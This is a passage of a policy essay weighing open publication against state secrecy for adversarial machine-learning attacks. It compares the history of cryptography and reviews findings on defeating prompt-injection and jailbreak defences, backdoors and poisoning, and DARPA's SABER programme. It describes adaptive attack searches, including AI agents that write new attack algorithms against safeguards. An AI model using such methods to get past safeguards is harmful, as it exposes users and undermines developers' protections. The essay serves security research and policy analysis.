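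There is no public evidence that CAISI withholds attacks for military use. It also has an ordinary reason to keep its tests private, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. But outsiders cannot tell from a published score which motive applies. In either case, users who ignore the warning or do not know that a product contains the model would remain exposed.

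## What open attack research does for defence, and whom it helps

When a government publishes a model's robustness score but keeps the attacks used to test it secret, outsiders have to trust that the attacks were strong, because nobody can measure robustness directly. A tester can measure accuracy on ordinary pictures by drawing a fair sample of them. But attackers search for inputs that make the model fail, so a tester measuring robustness has to search for them too.

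Suppose s(a) is the share of attempts in which attack a beats a defended model. Users need to know the highest s(a) among all possible attacks, but a tester can report only the highest among T, the attacks that somebody has tried:

max (a ∈ T) s(a) ≤ max (a ∈ all attacks) s(a)

A low measured attack success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the attacks tested were weak. Adding an attack to the test can raise the measured rate but never lower it, so withholding the best attacks can only make a defence look better.

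### Twelve defences and a second test

Researchers have learned this more than once. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on "obfuscated gradients". These defences disrupted the signal that shows an attacker how to change each pixel, but did not correct the model's mistakes. Attackers got around all seven by adapting their methods, and the thirteen defences mentioned earlier were broken in a similar way in 2020.

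Developers of defences for language models then repeated the mistake, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and agent hijacking. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested with a fixed list of old attack prompts, or with general attack software not adapted to the defence.

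The defences worked in four ways:

- **Extra instructions.** Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the model's input, for example by repeating the user's request after an untrusted document.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach the model to resist examples of attacks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a second model to flag suspicious text.
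- **Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs.

Nasr and colleagues mostly used old attack ideas but adapted them to each defence. In their main method, a language model proposed several malicious texts, and software tried each one on the defended system. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The first model then used the scores to write better versions, and this continued for up to 800 attempts. For some defences, the team instead trained an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that came closer to success.

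The table shows the results for seven of the defences on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template from a public test of agents.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
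| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The rate was 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and the team beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case it tried. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but agents that used it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

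People did better than the automated search. More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues gave to both the contestants and the search, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. A defence that survives automated attacks may therefore still fail against a determined person.

A broken defence can still be useful against an attacker who gets only a few attempts. In the contest's MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions beat one version of Gemini without the defence, and 0.4% beat it with the defence. An army trying to hijack an enemy's agent might get only one chance. However, the MELON challenge covered a single pair of tasks, and in the equivalent Spotlighting challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it against four of six models.

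### What has changed in 2026

Some developers now test their own defences more rigorously. *APEX* (2026) presents a defence for agents and tests it with three attacks adapted to it. None succeeded in the main tests, although adapting the attacks raised their success rate against rival defences by 2 to 27 percentage points. This is much better evidence than a test with old prompts, but the developers ran it themselves, and an outside team might find something they missed.

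Other results follow the old pattern. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines a three-layer defence against poisoned documents in AI systems that look up information. An attacker who read the first layer's published specification could beat that layer, because the specification gave the exact thresholds of its detectors. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same problem in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing private training data. These defences had looked strong because researchers kept testing them with the same fixed attacks.

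*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes a testing flaw that matters more for camouflage. Some image defences add a "dummy" category to catch altered pictures. Standard attack software counts a success as soon as the model stops assigning a picture to its true category, even if the picture lands in the dummy one, which does the defender no harm. The software then stops searching for a real mistake, so the defence appears much stronger than it is. An army that bought a detector based on such a test could miss vehicles hidden by a better attack.

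Leading language models have become much harder to break, but adaptive attacks still work better than fixed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Simple disguises, such as encoding the request, almost never worked. An automated search that adapted to the model's answers succeeded 10% to 12% of the time. A newer version of one model was less robust than its predecessor.

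Strong attacks are necessary for a good test but don't guarantee one. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows that, under the same attack, a guardrail's measured benefit can appear or disappear depending on the text that testers put in one of its internal fields. Testers who used the wrong text would not discover the error by using a stronger attack.

### What secret attacks would do to published scores

If Nasr and colleagues had kept their adaptive attack secret, MELON and PIGuard would both have a published attack success rate of 0% on Gemini. A hospital choosing between them would see no difference, and might reasonably conclude that either one solved the problem. Protect AI would seem to let through about half as many attacks as Model Armor, although the two did equally badly against the adaptive attack.

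If a state classified its best attacks, its own testers would know which defences were weak, but hospitals, banks and car makers would still choose defences using public scores. The harm would begin before any enemy used the attacks, because users who trust a defence give the model riskier tasks. Nasr and colleagues said they published because of this danger of false confidence. They noticed no completely new strategy among their successful attacks, so publication probably gave attackers little that they could not already have found.

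AI could let defenders make up for some of the missing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote, tested and improved new attack algorithms without human help. The best of these beat MetaSecAlign on 100% of the 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. Against an OpenAI model that screens messages for safety, agent-written attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published attack. *Claudini* argues that anyone who proposes a new defence should at least test it this way.

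But the agents depended heavily on published work. They normally started with a library of 33 known attacks, and most of their progress came from combining and tuning these. When one agent started with a single known attack and internet access, its best error score was 2.12, against 0.12 with the library (lower is better). If states stopped researchers from publishing attacks, defenders' agents would have less to build on.

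This evidence also supports worries about publication, because an attacker can give the same library to an agent. Secrecy would slow both sides, and probably defenders more, since an intelligence service can read the public library and add its own secret attacks. Secrecy also might not protect new discoveries for long. The two best agents in the experiment, one running on an American model and the other on a Chinese one, independently came up with the same idea.

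Agents are less proven at breaking defences for image models. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) introduced a test of whether they can do this without help. According to *Claudini*, the best agents beat 75% of the test's simplified defences but only 21% of the real ones. Newer agents may do better, but these figures suggest that defenders of image models still need attacks devised by people.

### Staying safe when the enemy knows the design

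An old rule in cryptography, set out by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, is that a military cipher should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "The enemy knows the system being used". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, recommend a similar attitude to AI. They accept that hiding a design makes an attack harder, since the attacker first has to work out how the system operates, but they object to relying on this because any flaw is still there for somebody to find.

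The rule works for ciphers because their users can publish the design and keep only a short key secret. If an enemy steals the key, the users can choose another. An AI model has no equivalent of a key. If an army loses a drone, the enemy may also get the weights of the drone's detector, which the army can replace only by retraining.

Tests of the defence MELON show roughly how much secrecy helps. On the model Llama 3.3, the adaptive search beat MELON 76% of the time when it had no information about the defence and 95% when it had full knowledge. Keeping the design secret therefore stopped about one attack in five. Secrecy might protect a military detector better, because an enemy cannot send it hundreds of test pictures.

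A few defences come close to Kerckhoffs's ideal. In "plan-then-execute" systems, an agent decides on its steps before it reads any untrusted text, so hidden instructions cannot add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their experiment because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their designs are public, but they suit only tasks that an agent can plan in advance. A military detector cannot work this way because it must react to whatever the enemy shows it.

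Some image defences also come with a mathematical proof of robustness. The proofs typically cover only changes too small for a person to notice, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, so they don't apply to visible changes such as paint on a truck.

Most models therefore don't meet Kerckhoffs's standard, and their owners have to decide whether hiding a flawed system is better than opening it to inspection. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, analyse this choice with game theory. Honest hackers report flaws, and dishonest ones exploit or sell them. Each hacker picks a system to examine, and examining a closed system costs more. If n hackers examine the same system, hacker i finds the flaw first with probability

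pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ))

where sᵢ is the hacker's skill and w is a function that gives more weight to greater skill.

As an invented example, suppose examining a closed system costs $10,000, and an honest and a dishonest hacker would each have a 50% chance of finding the flaw first. If the dishonest hacker could sell the flaw for $100,000, the expected profit is $50,000 minus the cost, or $40,000. If the honest hacker could earn a $5,000 reward, they would expect to lose $7,500, so they go elsewhere. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaw found first by someone who will exploit it.

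The argument fits military AI well in one respect, because a foreign intelligence service will spend almost anything to examine an enemy's detector and an honest outsider will not. But Park and Park assume that the flaws honest hackers find get fixed, and they do not model what happens after a discovery. Few flaws in AI models are completely fixed, so it matters less who finds them first. The proof is therefore a good reason to let people inspect AI systems, but a weaker reason to publish every working attack.

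### The case against assuming that publication helps

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, gave the most detailed argument that publishing AI research can do more harm than good. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security: attackers would build such a model anyway, defenders needed to study it, and secrecy never worked as a defence.

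Shevlane and Dafoe replied that publishing flaws works for software because its makers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and it spreads automatically over the internet. Other fields lack these advantages. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker that better withstands a nuclear attack. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

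The framework starts with what attackers gain from publication. They gain little if they would discover the knowledge themselves or get it from other attackers, if they cannot understand the research, or if they need a lot of extra money and skill to apply it. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it.

Publishing an attack helps defenders if it tells them something new and brings more people to work on the problem. They also need an effective fix that can reach everyone at risk without great expense. This is easier for a website, which its owner can fix in one place, than for millions of door locks, which nobody can change quickly.

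Shevlane and Dafoe also reject two common excuses for publishing. The first is that somebody else would soon publish the same result. They think researchers should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. The second is that today's attack seems harmless because of its weaknesses. Later papers may remove those weaknesses, so they would judge a line of research by where it is heading. They tentatively conclude that publishing would be bad for security in a significant fraction of cases, though they do not count the other benefits of open science.

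Criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which society can hardly give up. An attack on a detector exploits a machine that its owner can retrain or replace. AI models are therefore easier to repair than social habits, but harder to repair than software. Whether open attack research helps defenders more than attackers depends on the kind of research.

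Applying the framework to three papers discussed earlier shows how much it varies. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| | Camouflage paper by Fang and colleagues | Poisoning paper by Souly and colleagues | Defence paper *ARMOR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse it | A force hiding vehicles from drones | Anyone planting a backdoor | An army protecting its targeting system from deception |
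| Would they discover it anyway? | A major power probably would, a small force might not | A state could, at some expense | A major power probably would |
| How hard is it to use? | They must paint vehicles and test them outdoors | They must get documents into the training data | They need suitable images and computers |
| Can the other side respond? | Partly, by retraining and adding sensors | Yes, by checking data and models | Partly, by designing stronger attacks |
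| Can the response spread? | Slowly, from one model to the next | Fairly easily, since few companies train the largest models | Slowly, because each army keeps its attacks to itself |

The poisoning paper probably helped defenders more than attackers, because it revealed a danger defenders had underestimated without making the attack much easier. The balance is less clear for the camouflage paper. Major powers could work out the method themselves, so publication mostly helps smaller forces with competent engineers. The armies facing those forces can only partly respond.

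AI agents may let more people use published attack research. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that agents have sharply reduced the skill needed to break into computers, and that this favours attackers in the short term. They suggest that review boards should assess the most dangerous tools before publication, as in some biological research. An agent could also write the software for a camouflage attack, though someone would still have to paint the truck and check that the camouflage works.

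The proposal to choose a rule for the whole field is less convincing when states are involved. A government can restrict its own researchers, but not those in a rival country. If only one country stopped publishing camouflage papers, its opponents could still use papers from everywhere else, and its own hospitals and car makers would have fewer attacks to test their models against.

### Better defences as a military advantage

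The defence paper is the odd case in this framework because the person who misuses it is protecting a model. In the earlier invented example, camouflage had an 8% chance of working overall. If the enemy used a published defence to halve the chance that the pattern fools its detector, about four in 100 camouflaged trucks would escape detection instead of eight.

Robustness to deception can also make a weapon deadlier. Defense One's account of Chinese military research includes a 2024 study on how uncrewed underwater vehicles could recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship.

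Testing tools can also serve both defence and attack. RealSafe, a Chinese product from RealAI, automatically looks for inputs that fool a model and gives the customer a list of failures to repair. If the customer ran it on a copy of an opponent's model, the list would be a set of attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a presentation from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a research platform also called RealSafe, though the shared name does not establish that the product grew out of the platform. The presentation covers 15 attacks and 16 defences, and its history of the field includes work by American researchers such as Carlini.

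The Pentagon relies on open research too. IBM Research's *Introduction to HEART* presents free testing tools selected from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the public library that Bastian demonstrated to a defence audience in 2022. HEART is part of a Pentagon programme for testing AI. IBM Research's *DoD Tutorial* calls protection against these attacks "a matter of national security".

Public defence research is most useful to the army that relies most on AI to find targets. A force that mainly wants to hide a few missile launchers would prefer everyone's detectors to stay easy to fool. The United States and China both want to find targets with AI and to hide from it, so neither can easily tell whether it gains or loses from a given defence paper. Civilians in both countries benefit either way, which is a good reason to keep publishing defences even when the military effect is unclear.

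### Attacks that protect people

Some civilians need attacks because they want a model to fail. Researchers at the University of Chicago built three free tools for them. Fawkes slightly alters a person's photographs so that a face-recognition system trained on them learns a misleading version of the face. Glaze alters an artist's pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong style. Nightshade poisons the training data so that the generator may draw a cat when a user asks for a dog.

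These tools use the same methods as military evasion and poisoning. If governments classified the best attacks, the tools' designers would have to work with older ones, while the companies that train image generators continued to improve their models. Protesters who want to avoid face recognition would also have no access to the classified research.

Artists also need researchers to publish how such protection fails. In 2024 a team that included Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who both later worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed that simple steps such as enlarging a picture with software could remove much of the protection from Glaze and similar tools. The finding helped people who wanted to copy an artist's style. But artists cannot recall a picture once others have downloaded it, so they are better off knowing about the weakness before they post another.

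Better defences can also hurt artists and protesters who use attacks to protect themselves. A training method that protects a hospital's model from poisoned data could also help an image generator resist Nightshade or a police face recognition system resist Fawkes. Artists and protesters would then need new attacks, which they could get only if someone was still allowed to publish them.

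## How military demand and state secrecy reach researchers

Governments can limit what scientists publish by funding research on condition that they can review the results, by classifying part of the work, or by warning that publication may break an export law. They use these methods more often than outright bans, which are rare. Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is the closest earlier example of an openly published field that intelligence agencies wanted to keep secret. Its results, like those of robustness research, serve both sides, because a good cipher protects an enemy army's messages as well as a bank's.

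### A warning letter in 1977

Until the 1970s, cryptography was largely a government science. In 1976 Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, and his student Whitfield Diffie published the principles behind most modern encryption. According to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history for Stanford's alumni magazine, the NSA accepted that the two had not used classified material but still regarded their technique as classified.

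In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that publishing on encryption could violate arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recorded that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research and pointed to a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

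Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but warned Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because Stanford would find it harder to justify paying their legal costs. Hellman spoke for them while they stood on the stage, and the government took no action.

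The government did use legal force against some inventors. George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later, the patent office ordered him to keep its workings secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason and no end date. After protests, the office withdrew it in June 1978.

### Review by consent

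Inman first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but it had no chance in Congress. In 1980 the American Council on Education formed a study group with money from the National Science Foundation. Its members were mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

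In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary scheme instead. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a ruling from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could still ignore the advice.

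By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and everyone involved was satisfied with how it resolved both cases. Voluntary review was evidently light, but the count covers only papers that authors chose to submit. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, but it never did. Inman recalled that the scheme fell apart after a decade because cryptography had so many new uses.

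Inman also told Corrigan-Gibbs that encryption spread more slowly than he had expected, so the harm to American eavesdropping was smaller than he had feared. Inman later thought the NSA should have asked how quickly the researchers could make strong ciphers available to companies. This is one official's memory, but it is credible because it counts against the policy he had pursued.

### An attack that IBM kept secret

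The clearest case of successful secrecy involves the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM developed around 1974 with technical advice from the NSA. IBM's team already knew of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target's machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how encryption changes the difference.

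DES mixes each message with a secret key using an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If a and b are pieces of two messages and k is the key, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Suppose a is 1011, b is 0110 and k is 1100. Adding the key to both pieces gives 0111 and 1010, which differ by 1101. The original pieces also differ by 1101, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

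DES then passes the bits through lookup tables, where some output differences occur more often than others. In one table, a certain input difference leads to the same output difference in 8 of 32 possible pairs. The attacker can work out parts of the key by following the most likely differences through the cipher's 16 rounds.

IBM chose tables for the Data Encryption Standard (DES) that made the paths needed for one attack very unlikely. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained that the company kept its reasons secret after discussions with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked on many other ciphers, and deprived the United States of an advantage.

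Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and published it around 1990. They write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith told them, shortly before the book went to press, that IBM had known of the attack in 1974. Secrecy had therefore delayed open knowledge of it by about 16 years. Their attack on DES required the target's machine to encrypt about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or more than 1,000 terabytes of text. Coppersmith had helped create DES, but this requirement supports his claim that the design was strong.

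DES protected its users against an attack that most of them had never heard of. Designers elsewhere, such as the Japanese telephone company NTT, had no such help, and outsiders attacked versions of NTT's FEAL cipher with similar methods in 1988 and 1990. A state that secretly knew how to defeat image models could likewise help a favoured developer resist the attack and leave everyone else exposed.

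The silence also made people suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES. They were wrong about the tables, but the agency did weaken the cipher by pushing for a shorter key. Declassified documents show that it tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56, which made trying every key 256 times faster. Users could not tell from the published design which choices the NSA had made to protect them and which to help it eavesdrop.

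Private companies can now face the same choice, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 when they withheld their methods for attacking widely used cryptography.

### The Dual EC generator

Encryption is safe only if nobody can guess the keys, so software creates them with a random-number generator. In 2006 NIST approved one called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had proposed. It uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. In simplified form, if s is the generator's secret internal number,

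output = x(sQ)  and  next internal number = x(sP)

where x takes a point's first coordinate. Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. The output gives that person nearly all of the point sQ, and they can try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator leaves out. Multiplying the point by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and therefore the next internal number. The person can then predict everything the generator will produce, including encryption keys. Without d, nobody can do this in practice.

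Researchers publicly raised the possibility of such a backdoor in 2007. The generator was also much slower and less random than the alternatives, according to Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen in *Dual EC*. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in a widely used toolkit. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had been weakening encryption standards. NIST advised against the generator within days and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014.

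Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, trace the failure to NIST never expecting the NSA to act as an adversary. NIST had asked whether anyone had corrupted the generator, and found no evidence, but had not asked whether anyone could have. When a NIST researcher asked where the generator's points came from, the researcher was told that the NSA had said not to discuss it.

The NSA also lost control of the backdoor. Bloomberg reported that in 2012 hackers linked to the Chinese government changed the generator's settings in Juniper network equipment. Kostyuk and Landau conclude that this let China read traffic the equipment was supposed to protect.

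NIST nevertheless remained the main source of international encryption standards. It reviewed its procedures and promised more openness, and it had a good reputation from an earlier contest to replace DES, in which anyone could submit a cipher or attack the candidates. But Kostyuk and Landau also found that no other organisation could credibly do the job, so continued use of NIST's standards does not prove that everyone trusts it. NIST now publishes definitions and tests for attacks on AI, and the law requires it to consult the NSA on standards, so researchers abroad may reasonably ask what the NSA contributed.

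### Where the comparison with AI fails

Wallerstein doubted that the review scheme would suit other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also used cryptography itself, so its staff could judge what a paper meant for national security. Adversarial machine learning produced about 3,000 papers a year between 2021 and mid-2024. If an agency objected to the same share of papers as the NSA did, about one in 23, it would have to negotiate over about 130 a year, many by authors in other countries.

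Secrets also lasted longer in cryptography. In 1982 the NSA still used some encoding machines designed soon after the Second World War, and it was working on codes meant to last until 2030. An army, by contrast, may retrain a detector in weeks. General attack techniques can stay effective for years, but a state is unlikely to keep one to itself for 16 years when thousands of people, and increasingly AI agents, are looking for such techniques.

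IBM could strengthen DES for every user because they all relied on one design. Image models have no standard design that an agency could quietly improve, and no known design choices would protect them as well as IBM's tables protected DES.

Sabotage is harder to prove in an AI model than in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. If someone published a number d linking the generator's points P and Q, anyone could check it. AI models, however, can develop hidden weaknesses without sabotage. A model that has seen cows mainly on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker can exploit this as if it were a planted trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) calls these weaknesses "natural" Trojans. A researcher who finds a suspicious trigger may therefore never learn whether a state planted it.

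The comparison works best for published defences. The NSA feared that foreign governments would use academic ciphers to protect their messages, just as an army may fear that its enemy will use published training methods to protect its drones. Researchers published the ciphers anyway, and Inman came to think the damage was modest. This suggests that publishing AI defences may also do only modest damage, but armies may adopt them faster than governments adopted ciphers.

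### Money for open research and money for secret research

After failing to stop cryptographers from publishing, the NSA turned to research funding and technical standards, which it found easier to influence. From 1977 the National Science Foundation sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. In 1980 the NSA judged that results from projects by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest could harm national security, and suggested that both researchers apply to the NSA for funding instead. Adleman feared his work would end up classified. He and Rivest both eventually received ordinary grants.

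Reviewers also had trouble recognising important work in advance. The NSA had approved an earlier proposal from Rivest, who used the money to help develop RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems. According to an internal NSA history, Rivest had worded the proposal so generally that the agency "did not spot the threat".

Two recent programmes on attacks against AI show how much the terms of funding matter. TrojAI, which IARPA ran for the American intelligence agencies from 2020, paid university and company teams to find backdoors in models. DARPA's SABER pays for attacks on American military systems that use AI.

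| | TrojAI | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find and remove backdoors | Attack AI in ground vehicles and drones |
| Who can take part | Funded teams, plus anyone who wants to use the data | Mainly Americans with security clearances |
| Publication | Public datasets, leaderboard and final report | Only with DARPA's approval |

IARPA deliberately ran TrojAI in the open. It posted each round's results on a public leaderboard hosted by NIST, and Reese and colleagues argue that secrecy would have cut the programme off from talent around the world. Fewer outsiders took part than they had hoped, although researchers in several countries used the data.

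The programme also published results that an attacker could use. Its teams found that one fast detection method, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, works much less well on large models. Methods that work backwards to find the trigger did better but needed far more computing power. Nobody could be certain that a backdoor had been completely removed. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because nobody can search all the possible triggers. IARPA evidently thought defenders needed this information more than attackers did.

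DARPA's GARD programme, which worked on defences against deception in the early 2020s, was similarly open. It released free software and test data, including a platform called Armory for measuring how well defences withstand attacks.

SABER is much more closed. DARPA calls it "non-fundamental" research, which means that its participants do not have the usual academic freedom to publish. They need approval even before submitting a paper. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals, describes two exercises of nine months each. In one, attackers try to slow an autonomous ground vehicle. In the other, they try to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. DARPA scores the attackers with the formula

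ARTE = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the θ terms are weights. With equal weights of one-third, an attack that halves performance with T and C both at 0.5 scores 2. If T and C both fell to 0.3 and the attack still halved performance, the score would rise to about 2.7. DARPA wants scores to rise 40% above the starting level by the end of each exercise.

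The measurements would help show whether attacks that work in laboratories also work in the field at a reasonable cost, which is a major open question. Civilian users have fewer reasons than armies to worry about painted patterns, but they run similar detectors and may never see the answer.

SABER's stated purpose is to make American systems safer, and its attackers will report their findings to the systems' operators. But DARPA told bidders that the programme "is not interested in defense" and that ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones are within its scope. The results are also meant for Cyber Command, which carries out military operations in cyberspace. An attack toolkit built to test American drones could therefore also be used as a weapon.

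TrojAI and GARD studied general methods, while SABER tests systems that soldiers may use, and an army has good reason to hide faults in those systems. The programmes therefore do not prove that the US government is turning against open research. The concern is that money and expertise could move from the open programmes to the closed one without anyone deciding what outsiders still need to know.

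### Classification and review before publication

Classification makes it a crime to share certain information with people who lack permission. Researchers can comply most easily when they know what the government considers secret, but access to the rules may also be restricted. DARPA gave SABER's classification guide only to eligible organisations that asked for it by a deadline. In the 1970s, Hellman asked the NSA which areas of cryptography he should avoid, and its staff would not tell him.

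Review before publication can also affect people who are not working on secret projects. Adleman's December 1980 grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to withhold them for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated different terms. In 1982 President Reagan signed an order that left the first judgement about sensitivity to researchers.

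That year, the National Academy of Sciences concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken American security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The Academy recommended limiting contract clauses that control scientific information.

A 60-day wait, which mattered little for a cipher that would stay in use for decades, matters more for a flaw in a language model, because the developer may replace the model within months. If a model is in use for 180 days and a researcher finds a flaw on day 30, a 60-day review would take up 40% of the remaining 150 days in which a warning could help.

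### Export controls and foreign colleagues

Export laws can cover knowledge as well as goods. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty states on arms and dual-use exports, added controls aimed at the trade in spyware. The rules covered products that generate or deliver "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to send a working attack to a foreign software maker, even if they only wanted the flaw fixed. In 2015 HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities from the controls.

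The contest is good evidence that export rules can discourage helpful research by accident. It also shows that researchers can get such rules changed, though this took four years. The Wassenaar rules probably do not cover a painted pattern, because it does not break into a computer. They are more likely to apply to an attack that hijacks an agent and runs software.

A more direct case came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The ban followed a demonstration that a jailbreak could remove the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Anthropic responded by cutting off access for everyone. The department allowed selected partners and their foreign employees back on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable four days later, according to the America First Policy Institute's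 *Under the Radar*.

The controls did not stop anyone from publishing a paper, but for up to 18 days neither independent researchers nor the public had access to Fable. Access was lost because somebody had shown that the model's safeguards failed, and the loss kept outsiders from testing those safeguards. A researcher who finds the next jailbreak may hesitate to report it if colleagues could lose access to the model.

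The America First Policy Institute supports the controls and wants the government to learn about unreleased models too. It reports that more than half the researchers at leading AI companies are foreign nationals and sees them as a security risk. Controls like these could exclude that share of researchers from finding and fixing flaws.

China may also restrict exports of AI knowledge. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes draft controls on 23 AI technologies, which the commerce ministry proposed in October. The controls would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases. This would protect existing open research, but not necessarily unpublished results that a Chinese scientist wants to discuss with a foreign colleague.

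Security clearances limit collaboration even where export law does not. DARPA's SABER program admits foreign students only if they are permanent residents or otherwise count as "U.S. persons", and their universities must keep them away from classified work. DARPA also wants each project's lead scientist to be an American citizen. A professor whose students come from several countries would have to divide the group or turn down the money.

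China's 2021 rule on software flaws could make it hard for a Chinese and an American researcher who found a flaw together even to discuss it before publication.

### Recruitment and self-censorship

SABER looks for people with practical experience of attacking AI systems they know little about. The skill is scarce because most published attacks assume full knowledge of the model. Many of these people learned their methods in open research, and if they move to classified work, universities lose teachers and reviewers as well as papers. But armed forces need competent testers, and some people may return to open research with a better idea of which attacks matter in practice. There are no public figures on how many researchers have moved in either direction.

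Self-censorship is harder still to measure, because a researcher who drops a project leaves no record. It may have taken several forms among the cryptographers. Merkle and Pohlig let their professor speak for them, and MIT routinely sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. A researcher who cannot find out what is sensitive may also avoid a much larger area of research than any agency would have wanted to restrict.

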